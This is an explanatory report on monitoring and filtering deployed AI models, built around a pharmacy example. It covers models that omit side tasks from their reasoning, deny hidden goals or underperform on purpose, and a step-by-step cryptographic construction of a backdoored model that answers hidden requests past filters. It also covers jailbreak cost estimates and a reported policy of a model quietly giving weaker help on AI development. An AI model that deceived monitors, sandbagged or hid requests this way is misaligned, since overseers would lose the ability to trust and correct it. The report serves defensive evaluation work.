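A monitor could also read the model's reasoning, but none of the three providers gives the pharmacy more than a summary of it. Anthropic is testing a setting that returns the short progress updates some of its models write between tool calls. These updates can help the pharmacy follow a long task, but a model with a hidden task could omit any mention of it.

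A text-only monitor misses little when the harm requires visible steps. The text monitors in the FIBS tests had no access to the reasoning and still ranked almost 98% of pairs correctly. A monitor misses more when the only visible evidence is a short final answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied small models that pass text through the same layers several times, and found that monitors did much worse with the final answer alone than with the reasoning. In some of its examples, a cue planted in the prompt appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, which was too brief to include it.

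Raghav's results suggest that reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor less if the monitor has no guidance on what to look for. On GPT-OSS-20B, the untrained text monitor's score rose from 40% to 60% when it could read the reasoning for the current call. A different text monitor scored 36% even when it read that reasoning. A probe on the activations behind the same reasoning scored 93%.

Even a model's full written reasoning can leave out how it got its answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studied models that exploit a loophole, such as an answer given away in a problem's ID number, while their written reasoning looks like honest work. The paper's test cuts the reasoning off at various points and checks how early the model can produce the rewarded answer. A model that has copied the answer needs very little reasoning to produce it. The test outperformed the strongest monitor that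 read the reasoning by over 65% in mathematics, and another such monitor by over 30% in coding. A customer can't run the test on a closed model, because it requires stopping the hidden reasoning partway and forcing an answer.

A model can also leave things out of its written reasoning without being trained to hide them. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compared the open model GPT-OSS-20B with a version whose written reasoning is easier to control. The controllable version often completed side tasks without mentioning them in its reasoning, even when it was not told to conceal anything. Shorter reasoning did not fully explain the difference. When the researchers told it to hide the side task, a monitor reading its reasoning often became almost useless.

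A deployer who never sees the reasoning can't check for such changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers check for them and publish the results. It lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, and gives developers an indicator to report for each. The first condition is that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks.

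### Asking the model about its own answer

An outsider can build something like a probe from the model's replies. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, did this as follows:

1. They put a question to the model and recorded its answer.
2. They then asked about 50 follow-up questions, each separately, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recorded the probability of "yes" for each.
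3. Using examples where they knew whether the answer was right, they fitted a weight to each probability so that the weighted sum predicted correctness.

The method only needs the replies to shift in some regular way when the answer is wrong, so it doesn't depend on the model judging itself honestly. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences also gave useful numbers, though usually worse ones.

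The table shows how often the predictors ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The white-box predictor is linear and uses Llama's activations at the last token. The last column gives the result of asking GPT-4o-mini the same question ten times and measuring how often its answers agree.

| | Llama 3 70B, white-box | Llama 3 70B, follow-up questions | GPT-4o-mini, follow-up questions | GPT-4o-mini, repeated answers |
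|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-ended) | 71% | 95% | 68% | 70% |
| SQuAD (open-ended) | 71% | 89% | 71% | 72% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 87% | 90% | 78% | not run |
| DHate (hate speech) | 100% | 79% | 75% | not run |

On Llama, follow-up questions did far better than the white-box predictor on the open-ended tests and far worse on hate speech. The predictor used only a single token, so a more elaborate probe might have narrowed the gap on the open-ended tests. Follow-up questions were much weaker on the closed models. Sam and colleagues ran two open-ended tests each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and in three of the four cases some way of comparing repeated answers worked better. But follow-up questions beat repeated answers on mathematics and programming problems, with scores between 68% and 79%.

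They also helped reveal tampering. Sam and colleagues gave some copies of GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that told it to slip bugs into code, and the predictor distinguished these copies from clean ones every time. When the prompt told the model to answer questions wrongly, the predictor was 93% accurate. The pharmacy writes its own system prompt, so this method would be useful to it mainly because it might show that the model is following a planted instruction, which the experiment did not test.

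A predictor trained on one model can work on another, with some loss of performance. In the SQuAD test, a predictor trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 83% on the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 89% for one trained on the larger model. All the published transfers were between Llama models, so they don't show whether a predictor trained on an open surrogate would work on a closed model.

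The method works best when the API returns probabilities, which the APIs for the strongest closed models no longer do. The alternative is to ask each follow-up question several times and count the "yes" replies. Sam and colleagues found that this lowered the score by less than two points, but they tested it on GPT-3.5 with a benchmark where the full method scored only 59%, so the score had little room to fall. Repeating the questions is also expensive. Asking fifty questions ten times each takes 500 calls per answer. If each call sends 600 tokens, that costs about 60 cents at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, not counting any hidden reasoning, while the answer itself costs less than three cents. The pharmacy could afford this for an occasional audit but not for every customer.

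### True denials and false ones

If the assistant tells a customer that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe, a pharmacist, or a guard model with a good interaction table, can find the error in the text without knowing whether the assistant had the correct information. But the monitor needs the relevant knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on political questions that these models often answer falsely, and their probes ranked at least 98% of pairs correctly on all but the smallest model. The labels, however, came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had read only text. So a monitor from another country could catch these falsehoods without a probe, but one trained to give the same false answers could not.

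A monitor that reads only text can't detect a false statement when another model could truthfully write the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two versions of a model that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, so a text monitor can't tell them apart. A probe that reads the model's internal activations ranked 99.5% of the transcript pairs correctly.

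An outsider could in principle get close to the probe's performance with log-probabilities. After the model's denial, the outsider asks "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracts the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". Across eight models with hidden goals, the median score for this difference was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. Sampling replies can't replace log-probabilities, because a model that is nearly certain gives the same reply almost every time. Providers have withdrawn log-probabilities, which removes an outsider's best substitute for a probe on failures that text doesn't show.

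Even a probe finds only what is active in the model at the time. The FIBS team trained one model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but only when the system prompt described the customer as an enterprise. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials when the system prompt described a free user, perhaps because the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal in that setting. On another model, trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the probe scored 63%, not far above guessing.

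A hidden goal can still show up in what the model does. FAR.AI's deception team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny this unless the questioner gave a password. Someone without the password could still notice the word by comparing the model's physics answers with its other answers. Similarly, the pharmacy can't tell from a denial whether its assistant favours one brand of painkiller, but it can count how often the assistant recommends each brand, and to which customers.

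## What has been proved about filters outside the model

Every filter described so far let some attacks through. Better training or a larger guard model might catch the rest, unless no filter can catch every attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove several limits on filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* and conclude that black-box access to a model "will not suffice" to make it safe.

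If that held for the pharmacy's assistant, its filters would offer little protection. The theorems follow from standard cryptographic assumptions, but each covers only a particular kind of model, filter or harm. Two papers from 2026 make related claims about wrappers that rewrite prompts and wrappers that choose among answers.

### An untrusted model and a fast filter

Ball and colleagues consider a model that answers some prompts harmfully and a filter that passes or rejects each prompt. The filter's trainers can query the model as often as they like, but they can't see its weights. The filter must pass nearly all harmless prompts, since one that rejected everything would be safe but useless. It must also run much faster than the model.

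Most guard models run much faster than the models they protect. A revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models. A larger guard would add cost and delay.

For the theorem to apply, a filter must be much faster than the model. If the model takes *t* steps per token, the filter must take well under *t*^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. Ball and colleagues prove that such an ε exists but don't give its value. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps per token, the theorem would cover only filters that take well under a thousand. Without the value of ε, the pharmacy can't use the theorem to determine whether its own guard is too weak.

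The theorem also requires harmless prompts to vary a great deal, because the attacker uses that variety to hide the attack. Customers provide plenty of variety when they type freely, but the theorem would not apply to a form that only lets them pick two medicines from a list.

### A message that takes time to open

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. The puzzle locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computing. Making the puzzle takes very little time.

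To open it, a computer starts with a number *r*, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by *n*, and repeats this *t* times. The final number is the key:

key = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

Each squaring uses the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. But *n* is the product of two secret primes, and someone who knows them can compute the final result without doing every squaring.

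For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, then *n* = 77. With *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the key is 16. The person who chose the primes can use a shortcut. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes a fraction of a second. Nobody has proved that people without the primes have no shortcut, but decades of experience support that assumption.

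### Why some models have no fast prompt filter

Ball and colleagues construct a bad model and a matching way to write prompts for it. The construction works as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle and encodes the result so that it looks like random digits to anyone without the time to solve it.
2. A language model normally uses random digits to choose each token. The attacker has an ordinary model write a harmless prompt, but supplies the puzzle's digits in place of fresh ones. The prompt might ask about Sunday opening hours.
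3. The bad model works out which digits produced the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. If it finds no hidden request, it answers the prompt normally.

The digits can't always be recovered from a single token. If a token has a probability of 3/4, for example, three of the four possible settings of two binary digits select it, so the token doesn't reveal which of the three the attacker used. Ball and colleagues carry the unresolved part over into the next choice, so that the text as a whole determines every digit.

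A fast filter can't pick out these prompts. A filter that could would also be able to tell the puzzle's digits from random ones in less time than it takes to solve the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption about squaring. The bad model also answers almost all ordinary prompts the same way as the original, so ordinary testing would not expose it.

Ball and colleagues prove stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker, such as one with a planted back door. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, even a filter far more powerful than the model can't detect the attacker's prompts in a feasible amount of time.

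### When the answer looks harmless too

The bad model hides the request but not its answer, so a check on the answer can catch it, for example when it replies to a question about opening hours with instructions for making a poison. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters, using a model whose harmful answers also look innocent.

This model hides a locked message in the wording of an ordinary answer. A "harmfulness oracle" opens the message and rates the answer by what the message contains. The oracle represents what happens in the world after someone acts on the answer. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it, and it can use far more computation than either. No efficient filter can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

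The theorem thus covers stronger filters, but only for harm that is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of the hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A pharmacist can check a dangerous drug combination against a table, so the theorem does not apply to a filter that does the same.

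This result matters more when the person asking wants the hidden content. Glukhov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can get forbidden information past a filter by encrypting it with a key that the user holds. In the construction by Ball and colleagues, the user needs no key, only time to solve the puzzle. An innocent customer would never decode such a message, so it couldn't mislead her about her tablets.

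### Filters that rewrite the prompt

Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt before passing it to the model. Ball and colleagues connect these filters to *watermarks*, hidden statistical patterns that let the maker of a text recognise it later. Suppose a watermark survives every edit of a certain kind, such as swapping synonyms. An attacker can then put this watermark in a harmless-looking prompt, and a bad model can respond harmfully whenever it detects the mark. A filter that makes only edits of that kind can neither detect the mark nor remove it.

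How much this rules out depends on how well watermarks survive editing, and no known watermark survives all edits. A wrapper that replaces the customer's message with its own one-line summary might well destroy the mark. The formal theorem also requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key, a condition missing from the informal statement earlier in the paper.

### Does API access suffice?

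Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as one that should hold for any filter-based system. Gluch gave a narrower reading in a lecture at MIT in April 2026. According to Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes on the lecture, *Lecture 18* (2026), every honest model has a malicious replacement that defeats the filter. This does not imply that any particular deployed model is vulnerable.

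Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work whatever is inside the model, because outsiders can't see which model they have. This is right as a point about guarantees. The bad model behaves normally on ordinary prompts, so the pharmacy can't rule it out by sending more of them. A tester who suspected this exact construction could look for it, since writing the special prompts requires no secret. If the attacker and the model shared a key, the tester couldn't write those prompts.

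But the pharmacy is mainly worried about ordinary jailbreaks of an honestly trained model, and the theorem does not estimate how many of those a filter will miss. The theorem also does not conflict with smoothing certificates, which hold only for small changes to an input.

The prompt-filter theorem also doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald set this case aside for three reasons. Reasoning about such a filter would require looking inside the model. A filter that capable could replace the model if it were trustworthy, and would first have to be made safe if it weren't. Ball and colleagues raise the second point against a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to check the actions of AI agents with "Scientist AIs", systems that explain the world but pursue no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it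 oversees. Ball and colleagues see no reason, in that case, to use the untrusted system at all.

A deployer might use a second, equally capable model from a different provider as a guard, because the two models share only some of their failures and one can catch mistakes that the other makes. The pharmacy could afford this, though it might double the cost from about $260 to $520 per 10,000 questions. No theorem guarantees that it would work, and Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that an attacker might write prompts to fool the guard too.

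In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its weights and architecture. The theorems support the claim about resources only loosely, since they show that much weaker filters fail on some models. They don't show that a filter with access to the weights would succeed.

### Contrived flaws and real ones

Ball and colleagues admit that their bad model is contrived, but argue that contrived flaws in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. People had regarded the flaw as a theoretical edge case. Such cases are a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but we can't tell from them how many contrived flaws never led to real attacks.

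More direct evidence comes from Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, who took inspiration from the time-lock idea but used a much simpler disguise for harmful requests. They got forbidden answers from several production models, including versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta Magazine says the attack got past weak filters in front of the models, while Ball and colleagues say it got past the safety training inside them. If Ball and colleagues are right, the attack reveals little about outside filters. Fairoze also told the magazine that the team "didn't really use any actual cryptography", so a somewhat stronger filter could have seen through the disguise.

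Ball and colleagues ran a small test of outside filters with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through, and Google's ShieldGemma 79%. When the prompts were disguised in various simple ways, Llama Guard 2 let through 66–88%, depending on the disguise, and ShieldGemma 78–92%. Both filters are small models from 2024, and the test doesn't show whether a better one would do as badly. The results do support a modest version of the argument, that an attacker can exploit a gap in ability between the filter and the model.

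### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, reach a similar-sounding conclusion without cryptography. They study a wrapper *D* that turns each prompt *x* into another prompt *D*(*x*) before the model reads it. They prove that *D* can't have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
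- It makes every output strictly safe, with a risk score below a fixed threshold.

A one-dimensional example shows how the proof works. Let each prompt be a number *x* between 0 and 1, let its risk be *f*(*x*) = *x*, and call a prompt safe if its risk is below 0.5. The wrapper *D* must leave safe prompts unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. These numbers approach 0.5 and *D* is continuous, so *D*(0.5) = 0.5. That output has a risk of exactly 0.5, so it isn't strictly safe.

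The general proof follows the same steps for any connected set of prompts, meaning one that doesn't split into separate pieces. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, so any doubt is about how the theorem applies to a real wrapper.

The theorem means very little in this example. The wrapper *D*(*x*) = min(*x*, 0.5) is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone and never lets the risk exceed 0.5. Its only failure is that some outputs are exactly 0.5. A deployer who wants them strictly below 0.5 can use min(*x*, 0.49), which slightly alters the few safe prompts between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem poses no problem if behaviour at the threshold is benign.

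They also prove that some prompts can remain clearly unsafe, but this result has the further condition that risk rises steeply towards the dangerous prompts and changes much more slowly in the direction the wrapper moves them. In the one-dimensional example both slopes are 1, so the result doesn't apply there to any wrapper that changes a prompt.

Their experiments provide little support for this condition. They scored prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid that varied how indirectly each prompt asked for unsafe content and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 grid cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. The main test used a "wrapper" that changes nothing, so all 66 stayed unsafe. Another test used a wrapper that moved all 82 points almost at right angles to the direction that lowers risk, although the theorem requires safe points to stay where they are. The theorem predicted that three cells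 would stay unsafe, and they did, but this wrapper was designed to reduce risk very little.

The same study also tested wrappers that did not have to be continuous. When they could move a point by one grid step, 55 cells stayed unsafe. With five steps, three cells stayed unsafe, and with eight, none did. These wrappers moved points on a chart of recorded scores rather than rewriting real prompts, but the result suggests that a wrapper can work much better without continuity.

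### Real prompts have gaps between them

Real filters often make such jumps. A guard that passes a message at a score of 0.49 and blocks it at 0.51 isn't continuous. The paper's example of why continuity matters is a wrapper that leaves every *x* below 0.5 unchanged and sends everything else to 0. An ordinary filter does the same when it passes some messages unchanged and replaces the blocked ones with a stock request.

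The paper's introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences that have the structure it studies. But its statement of scope excludes discrete classifiers, hard blocklists, output filters, human review and systems that may reject a prompt. The remaining defences are mainly wrappers that smoothly rewrite every prompt they receive, and few deployers use them.

Text also doesn't form a connected space in any obvious way, because the number of possible messages is finite and nothing lies between one message and the next. Bhatt and colleagues deal with this by drawing a continuous risk surface through the observed prompts, which is always possible. But the troublesome point on that surface may not correspond to any message a customer could type.

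To answer this objection, they prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't need continuity. Suppose a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *s*. Then *u* and *s* both come out as *s*. So a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and never turns two different prompts into the same one must leave every unsafe prompt unsafe.

This hardly limits filters, since blocking works by treating many different attacks the same way. Suppose the pharmacy replaces every blocked message with "Ask the customer to speak to a pharmacist." The model can no longer distinguish an attack from an employee typing that sentence, but it doesn't need to. Bhatt and colleagues themselves say such a defence works by losing information. The wrapper should therefore log the original message before replacing it.

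### Filters with a limited number of tries

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) consider a wrapper that can query the model at most *q* times per prompt before selecting an output. They argue that some harm will always remain, because safety training usually reduces the chance of a harmful answer, for example from 5% to one in a million, without bringing it to zero.

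From this they claim that, for any *q*, no filter can reduce the rate of harmful outputs below some level above zero. As stated, this can't be right for a filter that can refuse. Their definition allows a filter that answers every message with "Please ask a pharmacist", which produces no harmful outputs.

The claim makes more sense if the filter has to return one of the model's own answers. Suppose each answer to a prompt is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the filter can always recognise a safe one. The filter fails only if all *q* answers are harmful, which has probability *p*^*q*. This probability is above zero, but it is only about one in a million when *p* = 0.42 and *q* = 16.

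The measured rates were far higher. The table shows the share of outputs labelled harmful when the filter picked the answer with the lowest risk score.

| Model | One query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret these figures as a floor. But the rate for the largest model fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 queries, so the data don't show where it would stop falling. The filter also scored risk by keywords, so it would often have failed to recognise the safest answer. On some prompts, every answer may have been harmful, in which case only a refusal would have helped. The harm labels also came from keywords, a limitation that Dutt and colleagues acknowledge.

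The supporting theorems come only with proof sketches. One gives a minimum harmful rate proportional to *d*/*m*, where *d* measures the complexity of the harmful cases and *m* is the number of queries. This minimum shrinks towards zero as the filter makes more queries, so it limits how fast a filter can improve but sets no permanent floor. Another theorem uses a hidden feature that no efficient filter can detect, much like the hidden requests of Ball and colleagues. It too covers specially constructed cases.

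### Which wrappers the theorems leave available

The table lists what each theorem assumes and which wrappers it doesn't rule out. None of the theorems applies to permission checks on tool calls, because those don't rely on recognising harmful text.

| Theorem | What it assumes | Wrappers it does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No fast prompt filter (Ball and colleagues) | A model built to find and answer hidden requests, a much faster filter, and varied harmless prompts | A filter about as strong as the model, a check on answers, or a form with a few fixed choices |
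| No prompt filter of any feasible strength (Ball and colleagues) | A model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key | A check on answers for harm that is easy to recognise |
| No output filter (Ball and colleagues) | Harm that takes far more computation to recognise than the filter can afford | A check for recognisable harm, such as a listed drug interaction |
| No filter that rewrites prompts (Ball and colleagues) | A shared key, and a watermark that survives all the edits the filter can make | Heavier rewriting that destroys the watermark, or a check on answers |
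| Defense Trilemma (Bhatt and colleagues) | Continuous rewriting, prompts without gaps between them, and safe prompts left unchanged | A filter that refuses, a check on answers, or a rewriter that also alters borderline safe prompts |
| Trilemma for finite sets (Bhatt and colleagues) | A wrapper that never turns two different prompts into the same one | Any filter that replaces blocked prompts with a stock message |
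| Floor under bounded filtering (Dutt and colleagues) | A filter that must return one of a limited number of the model's own answers | A filter that can refuse when no answer looks safe |

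## How a deployer can test a wrapper and notice when the model changes

The pharmacy has to test its own wrapper around the closed model to find out whether it works, because no theorem settles the question. It has to test the wrapper again whenever the provider changes something.

### What a clean test shows

If 300 attack prompts all fail against the wrapped system, the true success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 1% all 300 would fail only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). After *n* attacks with no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts, which cost about $78 at the prices used earlier for GPT-6.1 Sol. One successful attack among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

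This calculation requires 300 independent prompts. If the pharmacy wrote 30 rewordings of each of ten attacks, and rewordings of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, it effectively has ten results, and the limit is 26%.

The result also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those 300. Guard models that did well on public prompts missed far more of the new ones, and an adversary doesn't draw prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 gets through, a random test of 300 will miss it 97% of the time, but an adversary who searches for it and finds it can use it repeatedly.

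### Rare attacks and false alarms

The earlier example, in which more than nine in ten of a filter's alerts were wrong, assumed one attack per 1,000 requests. Attacks may be rarer. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. The pharmacy, with 10,000 requests a day, would get about 100 alerts a day. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each would need more than three hours a day to find about one attack.

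A better catch rate hardly helps, since perfect detection would add only five true alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.01%, and the pharmacy would need to run about 30,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm to confirm a rate that low. An easier remedy is to add a second, equally good filter that checks only what the first one flagged. This would leave 90 true alerts and 100 false ones if the two filters made independent mistakes, but they probably share some, because an innocent question about overdoses can set off both.

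Live traffic also doesn't reveal what the filter missed. Only five of the roughly 990,000 requests that passed were harmful, so a pharmacist would have to read about 200,000 of them at random to expect to find one. It is far easier to plant known attacks in the live request path and count how many get through.

### Testing against someone who adapts

Adaptive testing has defeated many published defences that had passed tests on fixed lists of attacks. The result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so a test report should include that number.

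OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both a fixed test and an adaptive one. The fixed test uses prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. In the adaptive test, attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI plots the adaptive result against the number of attempts the attacker is allowed, and the model passes at *n* attempts only if it withstands all of them.

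Small failure rates add up over repeated attempts. In OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, the share of attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% of the time at the new one. Real attackers learn from each failure, so these figures probably understate their chances.

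OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters used in deployment. The pharmacy needs the same kind of curve for the whole system, including its own wrapper. It could hire testers, explain the wrapper to them, and give each one 200 attempts through the ordinary chat window. If 20 testers all fail, their 4,000 attempts count as only 20 independent searches. The pharmacy could then conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% of similar testers would succeed within 200 attempts.

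The account the testers use may distort the result too. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can become more cautious with users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high risk. OpenAI might well flag an account that sends hundreds of attacks, and the pharmacy would then be testing a more cautious model than its customers get.

### How much effort it takes to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the safeguards of leading models since 2023. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

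An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break one system. Breaking another, released six months later, took about 40 times as much work: more than seven hours and a new attack. Both figures are for biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. AISI found that one model took much less expert time to break outside biology, and that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

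This matters to the pharmacy because providers did not build their strongest safeguards to stop its main risk, a false assurance about two medicines. The pharmacy also can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a science test and how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against them (R² = 0.097).

The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that outside testers in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

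*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques and ran it against four models. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. With expert help, the number of universal jailbreaks rose about tenfold on some models.

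Expert hours may also become a poor measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A deployer also can't count on a new AISI result for each model. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time.

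### One model name, several systems

A test result applies only to the system that was tested, and the provider can change that system without changing its name. The provider may update the weights, the filters, or the choice of model that answers when a filter is triggered, and it eventually retires the model. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores it published at launch.

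Claude Fable 5 went through several such changes in its first three months. At launch on June 9, 2026, Anthropic's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that users would be told. Willison (2026) quotes the system card on another limit, which users would not see. When asked to help develop advanced AI models, Fable 5 would itself keep responding but give less effective help. Fortune (2026) reported a day after the launch that Anthropic had backed down on this policy following complaints.

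Within days, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it returned on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

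Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model scored 54.8% on a software-engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June, while its scores on professional-services tasks were essentially the same. A deployer that watched only a general benchmark could therefore have seen a large change or none, depending on the benchmark. This is a good reason to watch for changes with prompts from one's own product.

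The August change is the one a pharmacy would have noticed. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered most requests related to biology and chemistry, which could easily include questions about overdoses. Anthropic then retrained the biology classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the new classifier went live on the company's own platforms on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. For a while, two pharmacies using the same model name on different platforms could get answers to the same question from different models. Flagged biology requests also now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The classifiers scan files and search results too, so text in a product review could trigger a switch even if the customer typed nothing unusual.

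### When the weaker model answers

Passing risky requests to an older model limits what an attacker can learn from the newest one, but it can also leave a product more exposed. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo quotes results from Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the September successor, with its production safeguards on.

When an automated attacker targeted coding tasks, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With a stronger attacker, the fallback answered 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on one of those. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests in that test. In a test of computer use, 21 of 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model.

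The classifier sends the most dangerous-looking requests to Opus 4.8, so some of the difference between the two models would appear even if they were equally easy to attack. Anthropic does report in its system card that fallback models answer some requests that the newer model would have refused, which is a reason to think the fallback is weaker. But on a benchmark of hidden instructions, about a quarter of the attempts triggered the fallback without doing any harm, so the effect of falling back depends on the attack.

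A deployer can compare how well the models in its own product resist attacks by sending the same attack set to each one directly. It should also record which model wrote every answer, because an average over both can hide a problem. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time on the main model and 10% of the time on the fallback, and the fallback answers 3% of ordinary requests. The average success rate is about 0.4%, but an attacker who reliably triggers the fallback will succeed 10% of the time.

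Outside testers had the same difficulty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professionals couldn't readily tell which model they were testing, and shows one benchmark on which every task fell back.

The size of such effects is also easy to misjudge. Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in safeguards. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, they scored 55.8% and 60.9%, each with a standard error of about two points, and paddo concludes that the gap is real. But if the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. The gap is then 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7% of the time. Anthropic's statement that safeguards intervened on some of these tasks is stronger evidence of a real gap than the scores are.

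### Has the model changed since the last test?

Providers announce some changes and not others. The pharmacy can check for the rest with a two-sample test, which compares replies from two dates to see whether the same system could plausibly have produced both. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applied such a test to language-model APIs, with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For the pharmacy it would work as follows:

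1. On the day the wrapper passes its safety tests, the pharmacy sends a fixed set of prompts, several times each, and stores the replies.
2. Later it sends the same prompts the same number of times.
3. It scores how similar each pair of replies to the same prompt is, for example by the share of character positions at which they match. It then calculates

   MMD² = (average similarity among old replies) + (average similarity among new replies) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new).

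4. It shuffles the replies at random between the old and new sets, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. If the real figure is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test signals a change.

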